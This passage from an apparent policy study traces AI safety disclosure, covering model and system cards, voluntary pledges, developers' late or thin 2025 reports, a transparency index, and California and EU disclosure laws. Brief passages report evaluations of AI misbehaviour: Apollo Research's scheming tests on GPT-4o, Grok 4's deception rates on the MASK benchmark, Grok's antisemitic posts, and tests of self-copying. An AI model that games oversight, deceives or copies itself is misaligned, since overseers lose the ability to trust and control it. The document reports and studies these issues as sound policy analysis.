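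The monitoring tool, launched in February 2025, was a voluntary questionnaire run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the policy research group CAIDP, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school among the first organisations to file. Each report describes an organisation's general practices, so it is of little use for checking what a developer disclosed about a particular model.

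The Seoul commitments dealt more with what a developer would do about a dangerous model. In the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and to assess whether their models had breached them. If they could not keep the risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also agreed to be open about how they carried this out, except where, in their own judgement, publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighed the benefit to society.

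Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the voluntary commitments in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), days before the Paris summit at which the frameworks were due. The text set no penalties, and several signatories missed the deadline. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

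### Thresholds give the card a new job

AI developers used safety frameworks to try to set in advance the level of risk that would stop a release. OpenAI had not done this in its GPT-4 card.

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment if its precautions fell behind its models' capabilities.

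As one of the policy's precautions for level 2, Anthropic also committed to publishing a model card for each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. Under it, OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the weapons category, a model rates low if it is no more useful than a textbook or search engine, and medium if it gives experts meaningfully better help. It rates high if it would let someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a known threat, and critical if it would let anyone do so.

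OpenAI planned to record the ratings on a scorecard before and after it added safeguards. It would deploy a model only if the ratings after safeguards were medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if they were high or lower. In the framework, OpenAI mentions system cards as an existing safety practice but doesn't promise to publish the scorecard. It began including the results in its system cards anyway, and in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) it said it would continue to do so with each frontier release.

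Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The framework set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, compared the three frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All three described ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and committed the developer to testing whether its models were approaching capability thresholds.

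Besides informing users, a card could now help outsiders judge whether the developer had followed its own policy when it released a model. But the developer still chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests, interpreted the results and could rewrite the policy.

### The GPT-4o system card

GPT-4o is a single model that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI released it for text in May 2024 and published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August. OpenAI wrote that it was sharing the card in line with its commitments to the White House. Most of the card is about speech, the model's main new ability.

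More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, examined the model from early March to late June. Ten began with an early version still in training. Thirty then tested a version with some safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases, the second of which used the iPhone app. OpenAI turned some of their findings into repeatable measurements of how often a failure occurred.

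During testing, for example, the model occasionally began to imitate the user's own voice. OpenAI built a classifier to end the conversation when it detected an unapproved voice. The company reported that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests but might cut off too many conversations in languages other than English. Training also increased how often the model correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice, from 83 to 98 percent of cases. These figures are more informative than the handpicked before-and-after answers in the GPT-4 card.

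OpenAI created many of the other speech tests by converting existing written tests with a voice generator. OpenAI acknowledged that generated speech might not represent real users, who speak with different intonation and background noise. It had also seen anecdotal evidence that noise and echoes weakened the model's safeguards.

#### Results by voice and language

OpenAI included some disaggregated evaluation. It compared three of its standard voices with 27 English voices from speakers of various countries and genders, and found that the model did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices. This comparison shows little about any one accent, because a poor result for one or two voices could have little effect on the overall result for 27.

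The language results are more detailed. On translated primary-school science questions, GPT-4o scored 94.8 percent in English, 86.5 percent in Swahili and between 65.8 and 75.4 percent in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba. The card's commentary contains mistakes. It says the Hausa score rose from 6.1 percent with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 71.4 percent with GPT-4o, but those figures are for Amharic. It also says the gap with English narrowed in every language on both this test and TruthfulQA, but on TruthfulQA the gap grew from 25.3 to 30.3 percentage points for Yoruba and from 13.6 to 17 for Swahili. Readers can find these errors because OpenAI printed the score for each language.

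#### The risk ratings

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, recommended the following ratings for the model before safeguards.

| Category | Rating | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | With 10 attempts at each task, solved 19% of high-school, 0% of college and 1% of professional hacking challenges |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Low | Trial of experts and novices answering questions about biological threats with the internet or with GPT-4o |
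| Persuasion | Borderline medium | AI-written text was more persuasive than professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, though not overall |
| Model autonomy | Low | Failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources |

The overall rating is the highest of the four, so GPT-4o was rated medium, the highest level at which OpenAI allowed deployment. In the biology trial, OpenAI used both the ordinary model and a version trained not to refuse dangerous questions. Including the second version is a sound way to test capability, because a refusal can hide what a model knows.

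The link between the evidence and the ratings is harder to follow. The framework defines medium cybersecurity risk partly by whether a model at least doubles an attacker's productivity, but the card reports the share of hacking challenges solved. A low rating is plausible for a model that did so badly, but OpenAI did not state what score would have raised it. The evidence for the weapons rating covered only biology. For persuasion, OpenAI used thresholds set before the study but did not print them.

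Persuasion was also the only category OpenAI rated above low risk. It rated the model's voice as low risk and its text as slightly above the threshold for medium. In a study of more than 3,800 people, the model's voice was less persuasive than a human one. Its audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65 percent of the effect of talking to a person. Eight months after these ratings, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through other policies.

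#### Third-party assessments

METR ran a simple GPT-4o agent on 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and compared its performance with that of people working under various time limits. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the capabilities it tested.

Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, tested GPT-4o for abilities needed for scheming, which it defines as an AI gaming its oversight to achieve a goal. The model reasoned well about other people's beliefs in question-and-answer tests but did poorly when it had to act on such reasoning. Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, though it had made only a modest effort to draw out the model's full abilities.

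Both assessments took place after OpenAI released the text version, so they could confirm or challenge the company's conclusions but could not affect the decision to launch that version.

### The case for standardisation

In March 2024, the NTIA published a report on AI accountability that drew on comments from companies, researchers and advocacy groups. Many commenters, including Anthropic, Hugging Face and Salesforce, supported datasheets, model cards and system cards, but several doubted that the documents were working well. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership warned that without clear standards, organisations might omit key information. Researchers at Berkeley said that releasing long cards was "incredibly important" but thought the cards did not meet the needs of users or affected communities. Data & Society, a research institute, said that without binding rules, documentation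 practices were "voluntary, scattered, and wholly unsynchronized".

The NTIA's comparison supported these doubts. Meta had broken down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, with 67 percent from a web collection called CCNet and 4.5 percent from GitHub. For Llama 2, it said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. Google had published a card for PaLM 2 that covered intended uses and limitations, but none for Bard, the chatbot that used the model. By contrast, the BigScience research project provided a concise model card for BLOOMZ, a detailed card for its dataset and a technical paper. The NTIA pointed out that such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is hiding information or does not have it.

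The commenters also had different readers in mind. Hugging Face focused on a model's prospective users, while the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, focused on experts. Mozilla thought the documents could give regulators a starting point for an investigation, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted cards that an average person could understand. The NTIA favoured several levels of detail for different readers. It also suggested that the government could make disclosures easier to find, as it does for company filings through a public database.

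The pledges did little to make models easier to compare, because they listed topics for reports without specifying tests. OpenAI measured GPT-4o's hacking ability on 172 challenges. Another signatory could keep the same pledge using entirely different challenges, and readers could not then tell which model was more dangerous.

### Why developers published before the law required it

OpenAI cited the White House pledge in the GPT-4o card, so the pledge was at least part of its stated reason for publishing. The pledge cannot explain why the practice began, because OpenAI and Anthropic had published the GPT-4 and Claude 2 documents before they signed it. A later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* names building trust as an aim, including confidence that the company is meeting its commitments. The seven White House signatories likewise described red-teaming as essential for successful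 products and public confidence. Companies write such statements for the public, so the statements are better evidence of how a company wanted to appear than of why it acted.

Some documents also show an interest in future rules. The White House text describes the commitments as designed to advance a legal and policy regime for generative AI. In a later version of its scaling policy, Anthropic said it would release evaluation materials partly "to advance the public dialogue on the regulation of frontier AI model risks". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the commitments might shape later rules. It was right, since *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that new legislation was building the frameworks into reporting requirements. One can reasonably infer that companies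 hoped for laws that would require little more than they were already doing.

The evidence for imitation is mostly circumstantial. Three rivals published similar frameworks within eight months. In its framework, OpenAI credited other organisations for their Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches, so it knew of the earlier policies and approved of them. But the resemblance may also have come from shared advisers, which DiMaggio and Powell would call normative pressure. Anthropic thanked the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team for substantial advice on its policy, and the same organisation had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI.

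Some evidence suggests that staff regarded the cards as a professional norm. Anthropic's policy listed model cards among "current deployment best practices", and OpenAI told the NTIA that outsiders could reasonably expect information on a system's effects and safeguards. The GPT-4o card credited more than 50 contributors by name, much as a scientific paper does. The work therefore carried some recognition inside OpenAI, though staff might still not have insisted on publication if managers had objected.

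Enforcement probably depended mostly on reputation, because the pledges had no other penalty. When Google released a leading model without a card in March 2025, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, responded by quoting the company's promises. But a company did not necessarily need a good document to have a good reputation. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post from May 2024, observed that people gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google credit for having safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans contained or whether the companies followed them.

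## Late, thin and missing reports in 2025

In 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model whose safety report was late, brief or missing. All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and all except xAI had also signed the White House ones. Neither pledge set a deadline for reports on individual models, so a company could go weeks after a release without publishing safety results and still argue that it had kept its commitments.

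| Model | Public release in 2025 | First safety document | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February | System card 22 days later | It had tested the product rigorously |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | Brief card on 16 April | The release was "experimental" |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April | Brief card within days | None reported |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April | No card, some test scores in May | It was "not a frontier model" |
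| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | Card dated 20 August | Did not answer reporters |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, it advertised the model's lead on industry benchmarks but published no safety results. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that the release was experimental and that Google would publish a card when the model was ready for production. But TIME reported that Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

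Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had a cover and seven pages, although press reports counted six or eight. Its safety figures came from five automated tests that compared the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. On text requests, for example, the rate of policy violations was 3.6 percentage points lower. Google did not give either model's rate, so the fall could have been from 4 percent to 0.4 percent or from 40 percent to 36.4 percent. Google also mentioned testing for dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, but it gave no results and promised to publish a separate report soon.

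Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have decided to withhold the results until it released the model to everyone. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) also quotes Google's reply that any suggestion it had broken a commitment was "inaccurate".

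On 28 April, after the public had been using the model for a month, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that contained the missing results. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated again on 9 May, reported that the March model had reached none of Google's critical capability levels but had crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google sets this threshold as an early warning, well below the critical level at which a model could help attackers cut the cost of a major attack by a factor of ten or more. Google planned to test its models more often and to speed up its precautions.

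It is also unclear when Google ran these tests. In the first card, it listed them among evaluations done "prior to release". In the May version, it moved them to a separate section and dropped those words from the general description. It added that tests of Gemini 2.0, the previous model, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Under Google's framework, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company can assume that models developed before the next round of testing will stay below the critical level. Google could therefore have followed its framework without finishing these tests before launch. But in Seoul it had promised to assess each frontier model's risks before deploying it, and results from an older model are weak evidence about a much more capable one.

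The simpler safety figures changed too. For the same March model, Google first reported a 4.2-point fall in violations on requests containing images, then revised its tests and reported a fall of 0.8 points. In June, after further revisions, it reported that the final version violated the policy 1.8 points more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google reviewed the violations by hand and found that they were either false alarms or not serious. Still, the first card had given too favourable an impression.

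Google published its full technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, on 17 June, the day it made the model generally available, as Doshi (2025) announced in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*. This report was much more informative. It showed, for instance, that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content 24.3 percent of the time when other AI models tried to provoke it, compared with 43.5 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google also disclosed, without giving figures, that its models were more likely to make unfounded inferences about people with lighter skin when shown a photograph.

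The June report also described the work of outside testers, whom Google paid but did not name. They had several weeks to test the May preview version but did not test the final model. Their findings came too late to inform the March launch.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the governments and other outsiders that had tested each release, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It then told TIME that the institute had received the model only after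 the March release, and named three other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

Google had a fair defence on timing, since it had never promised a date. Its April card did not meet the White House commitments on content, because it lacked adversarial testing results and any discussion of bias, though Google had supplied most of this by June. Its record was weakest on the Seoul promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risk. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* treated it as an explicit violation that Google refused to say whether governments had tested the model. Google explained in June how outside groups had worked, but it answered the question about the British institute only after five months and a parliamentary letter.

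### GPT-4.1 and Llama 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did better on many benchmarks. Google's May card lists scores for GPT-4.1 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on six benchmarks. o3 leads on all six, with 83.3 percent against 66.3 percent on a set of advanced science questions.

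This defence fits the pledges, since both covered only models at or beyond the frontier and GPT-4.1 was probably behind it. But it was harder for OpenAI to explain why users did not need the information. The company promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that the new model beat GPT-4o by 21.4 percentage points on a benchmark of software tasks in internal tests. GPT-4o's card had rated that model medium risk overall, and Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had passed a higher threshold. OpenAI soon added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT as well.

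OpenAI could not make the same argument about Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It published a system card for the tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's, but attracted less criticism.

Meta published a card for Llama 4 at about the time of release. AI safety experts criticised it as short and lacking in detail, and Kahn and Nolan judged it similar to Google's first card in both respects. Neither of Fortune's April reports includes a reply from Meta. The pledges named topics but set no minimum length, so a short card alone did not break them. But developers who downloaded Llama 4's weights needed detailed results more than the customers of a company that runs its own safeguards, and Meta could not recall the weights if a later test went badly.

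### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration on 9 July but published no safety report with the model. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler", which the presenters did not mention, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

Researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that there was no information about any safety testing. xAI did not respond when Fortune asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, wrote that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Users also discovered that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions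 before answering political questions. xAI confirmed the behaviour, explained how it arose and changed the model's standing instructions.

xAI eventually published a card. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" 20 August, six weeks after the launch. That date does not prove when the card first went online, and TIME still reported on 29 August that no safety report had appeared. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critic's post written about two weeks after the card's publication, records that xAI released its first model card along with its risk management framework, so TIME had probably missed the card.

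The Grok 4 card has seven pages of text and more test results than Google's first card. xAI tested the model without safeguards to measure its dangerous knowledge. The version for programmers scored 47 percent on a test of finding mistakes in biological laboratory protocols, compared with 38.4 percent for human experts. It scored 60 percent on questions about problems in virology experiments, compared with 22.1 percent for the experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had installed filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. It did not say when, so readers cannot tell whether the filters were working when the public gained access to the model on 9 July.

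The behavioural results are similarly limited because they describe the system available in August. xAI credited a new standing instruction with sharply reducing deception and political bias but did not publish the scores without it. It measured deception with the MASK benchmark, which compares what a model says when lying is advantageous with the beliefs it states in a neutral setting. Grok 4 contradicted those beliefs on 43 percent of the questions, even with the instruction to be honest.

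xAI's new framework required this figure to be below 50 percent. A week after publishing the framework, the company announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI argued in the model's card that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model mainly for programming. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI did not directly acknowledge exceeding its own limit. The post also argues that MASK is a poor measure of the risk of losing control of an AI. In this case, the card gave outsiders enough information to check the company against its policy, but this did not affect the release.

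The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting, and xAI did report on capabilities and safeguards. It said less about the role of outsiders. It cited "third-party testing" as evidence that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional, but did not name the tester or give the results.

### Gaps in the pledges

A company can delay its report by calling a release a "preview". Google's model was in public use for 84 days before it became generally available. A staged release can be a sensible precaution, as it was with DALL·E 2, but only if the developer keeps the number of users small, and Google's "experimental" model was available to anyone with an account.

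The word "frontier" also leaves room for interpretation, because it depends on how a model compares with others rather than on what it can do. A company that sells a powerful reasoning model and a cheaper, faster one can exempt the cheaper one, even if far more people use it and it is more capable than last year's flagship. The developer also chooses the benchmarks for the comparison. As the best models improve, a model with any given level of dangerous capability will eventually fall below the frontier, and the pledges will no longer cover it.

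Bankston worried that Google's plan to publish a full safety report "once per model family" would exclude versions adapted for special purposes, which can behave very differently from the original. Even ordinary updates changed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between the March and May versions, its score on a programming benchmark rose from 70.4 to 75.6 percent, while its score on a mathematics competition fell from 86.7 to 83.0 percent. For the May version, Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and relied on the March results for the other dangerous capabilities. Google did not apply the family rule to model cards, and published a separate card for a variant called Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

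A developer could solve all of these problems by publishing a short report on the day the public gets access, covering what it has tested so far and what it has carried over from an earlier model. The British lawmakers' definition of deployment would determine that date, but not how much testing to repeat for a small update. Rerunning every test for each minor version would cost a lot, and users would often learn little from the results.

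### What the criticism changed

Some information appeared soon after critics asked for it, but this is weak evidence that they caused its publication. Google had called its card "forthcoming" before Fortune's first article, and had said in that first card that it would publish the dangerous-capability results. Criticism had its clearest effect in August, when Google answered a question it had avoided since April about the British government's testing.

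OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025, about a month after it released GPT-4.1. This web page shows how the company's models score on tests of disallowed content, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), factual errors and conflicting instructions. It included GPT-4.1, so users could finally compare its behaviour with that of other models. A web page is also easier to update than a card. But the hub did not provide the ratings for dangerous capabilities that a system card would have contained, or OpenAI's reasons for judging a release acceptable.

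Later releases were better documented. OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5 on the day of its release in August. xAI's next major card, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), is dated 19 September, the day the company announced the model. Google wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published in November, that it was including more essential information than in previous cards, and it issued a separate report on frontier safety. By then lawmakers in Europe and California had also adopted disclosure rules, which added to the pressure on these companies from public criticism.

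### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best attempt to measure whether the industry as a whole was becoming more secretive, which individual cases cannot show. Researchers at Stanford and other universities first published it in October 2023. It scores companies by how many of 100 indicators they satisfy. Each indicator specifies something a developer might disclose and comes with notes and an example of a satisfactory answer.

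In the 2025 edition, 34 of the indicators cover the resources used to build a model. To meet one of them, a company must disclose the five main sources of each type of training data, such as licensed or synthetic data. Others concern pay for data and the energy used in training. The remaining indicators cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and its use and effects on society after release. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could earn a point by clearly describing a poor practice.

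The researchers produce a score by choosing the indicators and companies, gathering what each company has disclosed, comparing it with the criteria, and then letting the company respond and add information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the three editions differed.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
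| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Source of information | Researchers searched public documents | Companies submitted reports | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers compiled six |

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The paper by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the 2025 edition.

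Much of the 2024 increase came from the change of method. When the researchers asked companies for reports, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This made them more transparent, but they might not have disclosed the information without being asked.

Changes in method also explain part of the 2025 fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* tightened the criteria for several indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Midjourney and xAI received the lowest scores, 14 points each, and the other two averaged about 30. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall, though this estimate is rough because five companies from the 2024 edition had also dropped out. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, and Anthropic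 and five others did not submit one in 2025.

Still, some of the decline was real. Stricter indicators could easily explain the drops of 2 to 6 points at Amazon, Anthropic and Google, but OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37 under the same indicators. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

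The index scored each company on one flagship model, so it does not directly measure the year's missing reports. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists those models as o3 for OpenAI and Grok 3 for xAI. The absence of a GPT-4.1 card therefore did not lower OpenAI's score, and xAI's 14 points do not indicate the quality of the Grok 4 card. The researchers did score Gemini 2.5 for Google and Llama 4 for Meta.

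### Why large developers score in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies try to avoid especially low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, a very low score hurts a company's reputation, but scoring far above its rivals does little to improve it.

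The 2025 cases offer some support for this, since even brief cards were enough for Google and Meta to compare favourably with xAI. Both had received severe criticism for those cards in April. But in July, when Barak criticised xAI for publishing nothing, he named Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that usually publish cards, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*.

The scores are weaker evidence for the inference. Which companies fall in the middle depends on who else is in the index, and adding xAI and Midjourney put two companies below the large developers. Alibaba and DeepSeek also scored in the middle, though neither belongs to the forum. Meta lost 29 points, which does not suggest that it was working hard to protect its ranking. Wan and colleagues also conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company values transparency, rather than pressures across the industry.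 That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a shared incentive among the five.

Another explanation is that disclosure has become riskier for the largest companies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in 2025, and a detailed list of training data could help the next claimant. Rivals can learn from figures on training compute. Companies facing the same risks might publish long safety evaluations but withhold details about data and compute. They could then get similar scores even if they ignored the index.

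Customers may matter more than general reputation. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which can demand documentation before they buy. IBM scored 95 and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. Its researchers proposed FactSheets in 2018, expecting customer demand to help spread them. Amazon also focuses on businesses but scored far lower, so demand from business customers does not guarantee openness. Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects companies were most secretive about, and suggested that governments consider whether to require it.

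## Disclosure becomes law, 2025–2026

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of the largest AI models to publish a report on each model by the time they release it. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models had already begun to apply on 2 August 2025 (DLA Piper, 2025). The two laws cover some of the same information, but California's reports go to the public, while most of the EU's go to regulators and to companies that build products on the models.

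### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 was California's second attempt. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener's new bill was intended to carry out the recommendations they published in June 2025. An analysis by the California State Assembly called it much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", because it relied on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up provisions on safety and liability.

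*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 1 trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations (6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³), just over the threshold.

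A fixed computing threshold closes one gap in the voluntary pledges, which covered a model only if it compared well with its rivals. Under SB 53, OpenAI's defence of the missing GPT-4.1 card would depend on how much computing went into the model. But developers often keep that figure secret, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the law covers a model. The statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, taking this problem into account. Legislators also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

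Any company that trains or starts to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that spends heavily on computing but has little revenue therefore has fewer duties than a large developer with a similar model.

### What they must publish

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. These items correspond to two of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, model details and intended use.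 They don't include training data, metrics or test results.

A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. The statute sets no minimum for outside evaluation, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently meet this requirement by saying so.

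The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. Unequal error rates across groups, the harm that led to model cards, fall far outside this definition, and a developer can comply without reporting error rates for any group of people.

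The statute made safety frameworks a legal requirement for large developers. Each must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, security for unreleased weights, outside assessment, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The statute does not set the thresholds or specify how strict the precautions must be.

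Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This improves on the pledges, which let a company withhold a result without telling anyone. However, a large developer only has to publish summaries of its risk assessments, and it doesn't have to mark the details it leaves out of a summary as redactions.

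Unlike the pledges, the statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

### How a system card satisfies the law

Developers can comply by publishing the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", instead of writing a separate transparency report. The law encourages, but does not require, them to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

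SB 53 therefore made an existing practice mandatory. The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. A company that already published long system cards on release day needed to change little. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, coercive pressure arrived after imitation and professional norms had spread the practice, and it fell mainly on companies that published late or not at all.

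Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental when its safety results were late. Under SB 53, a model counts as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A release to hundreds of millions of users could hardly fit that exception, so the same conduct in 2026 would probably break the law if Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the computing threshold.

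It is harder to judge when an update requires a new report. The statute doesn't define a "substantially modified" model, and instead requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides. A developer could set a high threshold and release a series of small updates without new reports, even if their combined effect was large.

### The EU's documents

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models a broader set of duties. They must document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build it into their own products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce risks, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's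 threshold. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights as the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, so the EU's concerns are also wider than California's.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code contains two documents that resemble parts of a model or system card.

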